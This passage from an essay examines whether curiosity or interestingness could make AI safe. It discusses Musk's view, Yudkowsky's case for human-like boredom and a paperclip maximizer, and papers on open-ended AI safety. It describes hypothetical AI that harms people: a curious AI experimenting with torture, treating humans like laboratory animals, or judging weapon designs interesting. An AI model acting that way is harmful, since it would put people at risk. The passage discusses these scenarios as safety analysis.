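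Musk still held this view in an interview broadcast in October 2026. According to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited Chinese version of the interview, Musk said that pursuing truth and being curious about the universe are the most important principles for making AI safe. In Huxiu's summary, an AI with this curiosity would regard human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution.

The results on novelty seeking create a dilemma for this view. An AI needs some measure by which Earth is more interesting than Mars. If the measure is prediction error, a screen of static scores higher than either planet. If it is learning progress, the answer depends on what the AI has already learned. Earth's advantage would shrink as the AI came to understand it, and an endless series of trivial puzzles would then score higher. If the measure comes from a model trained on human writing, Earth scores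 far higher than Mars, but only because people, who live on Earth, find it interesting. The AI's curiosity then depends on the human values it was supposed to make unnecessary.

A defender could look for a measure that ignores noise and trivia without taking its standard from people. Compression progress is the most developed candidate, but it is open to the encryption objection, and FERMAT's formulas still depended on a textbook. These failures don't rule out such a measure.

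The dilemma also eases as learners improve, because a learner that generalised well would gain little from trivial variations. It could still gain from an endless supply of puzzles that are hard even for a very capable mind. It could make these anywhere, including on Mars, and nothing in the measure would direct it back to people.

Even an AI that found humans more interesting than anything else might not care about their welfare. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a forum post, points out that a curious AI might want to know the effects of different methods of torture. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book co-written by Yudkowsky, argues that happy, healthy and free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths, so an AI that valued truth above all else would have better uses for the same resources. Huxiu's summary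 contains a similar worry, since Musk also expects a superintelligence to treat humans roughly as humans treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. Humans have also kept chimpanzees in laboratories, which is a much worse fate.

### Yudkowsky's case for boredom

Yudkowsky (2009) asked in *In Praise of Boredom* whether other minds would share the human sense of what is repetitive. He named boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value.

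Human boredom is selective. People don't tire of breathing, although every breath is much like the last, but they would tire of playing one level of Super Mario Bros. forever, even if the pixels changed colour slightly each time. Yudkowsky proposes that minds shouldn't get bored with low-level processes such as breathing, or with high-level habits such as changing their beliefs in response to evidence. They should look for novelty at the levels in between, where each new activity teaches a new insight.

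Yudkowsky argues that not every rational agent would end up with something like this. Every agent has to balance exploring new options against exploiting the best one it knows, but an agent with some other goal explores only as long as exploring helps it reach that goal, and then repeats the best method it has found.

Suppose a machine that values only paperclips makes 100 a day and has 1,000 days left. If it spends a day on research, it makes no paperclips that day. Research that would raise output by 1 a day is well worth doing, because it would add 999 paperclips over the remaining days. Once the best remaining idea would add only 0.05 a day, the gain is about 50, which is less than the 100 lost, so the machine should stop looking. From then on, it makes paperclips in the same way every day. A longer future would postpone this point, but not remove it if the possible improvements eventually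 run out.

One can object that the example depends on running out of things to discover. In a mostly unexplored space, any efficient searcher avoids repeating itself, so boredom might be useful to almost every mind for a very long time. This is a fair point about behaviour, and the universe may be large enough for it to matter. But what counts as repetition depends on the goal. A symphony and a silent room are equally useless to the paperclip machine, so it has no reason to tell them apart, and its exploration would produce a great variety of factories but no music.

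Yudkowsky thinks aliens might feel boredom too. Evolution turned a useful policy into something people value for its own sake, and it might have done the same to aliens. If their boredom was like ours, the two civilisations would enjoy visiting each other. If a slightly different shade of pixel was enough to keep them entertained, most of their civilisation would look to us like endless repetition. As with an agent that happily rearranges silverware, no fact about what they enjoy would show that they were making a mistake.

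This view supports a moderate form of the claim about content, since many possible minds would not share human boredom, though some might. It also makes importing human judgments easier to defend. If people value a steady supply of new insights for its own sake, a machine that works on their behalf should get its sense of boredom from them.

It is less clear that Yudkowsky has described what people in general value. A commenter on the essay suspected that it described Yudkowsky's own boredom. The commenter thought that many people are happy to succeed in the same way year after year, and want new cars and promotions for the status. Another commenter distinguished people who can play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times from people who need each new instalment of Final Fantasy. Yudkowsky argues from evolution and hypothetical minds, not survey data, so his argument can't settle how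 many people share his kind of boredom. Anyone who wanted to build human boredom into a system would have to choose which people to model it on.

### Interesting and good

A language model that perfectly reproduced human judgments of what is interesting would rate some harmful ideas highly. People are fascinated by plagues, wars and swindles, and write about them at length. A new way to make a virus more contagious would be novel, difficult and highly instructive. Developers train many language models to refuse to help with such things, but this restraint is separate from the models' judgments of what is interesting, so a model used as a judge could have either without the other.

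*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes the ideal objective, which is what the experimenter wants, including that nobody gets hurt, from the explicit incentives, which are what the algorithm rewards. The agents that the search produces may also have incentives of their own. In OMNI, the explicit incentives are learning progress and the language model's judgment of what is interesting. Anything else the researchers hope for, such as useful or harmless skills, belongs to the ideal objective and affects the search only as far as that judgment reflects it.

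In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is closer to a guess about what will stimulate invention, whereas in ordinary machine learning engineers try to make it express directly what they want. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter in open-ended search to someone who regulates an economy or allocates research funds, and they think such indirect incentives make the results harder to control.

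They also see a hopeful side. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but it produced people who use contraception, question their own desires, and pursue justice and art. In their view, nearly everything of moral worth came from humans going beyond the incentive that shaped them. A defender of curiosity could argue similarly that a search for the interesting might produce agents who care about much more than what is interesting.

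It might, but agents that are free to depart from the incentive could also do so in a bad direction. Ecoffet and colleagues also discuss the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can be extremely capable and still pursue a pointless or harmful goal. Whether such agents would tend towards good values may depend on whether moral realism, the view that some ethical truths are objective, is correct. If it is, capable agents are more likely to reason their way to the same moral judgments. Some similarly hope that different minds will come to share one conception of interestingness, but philosophers have settled neither question.

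Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension between creativity and control by imagining two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share. The free society will probably invent more, but its inventions may include better biological and nuclear weapons, which it will also share. A better judge of what is interesting would help the free society find important discoveries sooner, including these weapons.

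Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) apply this concern directly to models of interestingness in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, warning that such models may not match human values. They argue that an open-ended system can't maximize speed, novelty and safety all at once. A safety check also becomes less informative over time, even if it correctly finds today's artifacts harmless, because the system is supposed to keep producing things that nobody could have predicted from them.

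They also suggest that people who live among a machine's products for long enough may change what they value, so that human preferences adapt to the machine. If developers then train the next judge on what those people write, its judgments will still come from human data, but part of what it learns will have come from the previous machine.

The proposals for making open-ended search safer all add something to the measure of what is interesting. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, and having people or other models monitor the results as they appear. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a simple benchmark in which a search has to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever crashing a robot into a wall. Ordinary novelty search would do badly on it, because it counts a crash in a new place as a discovery.
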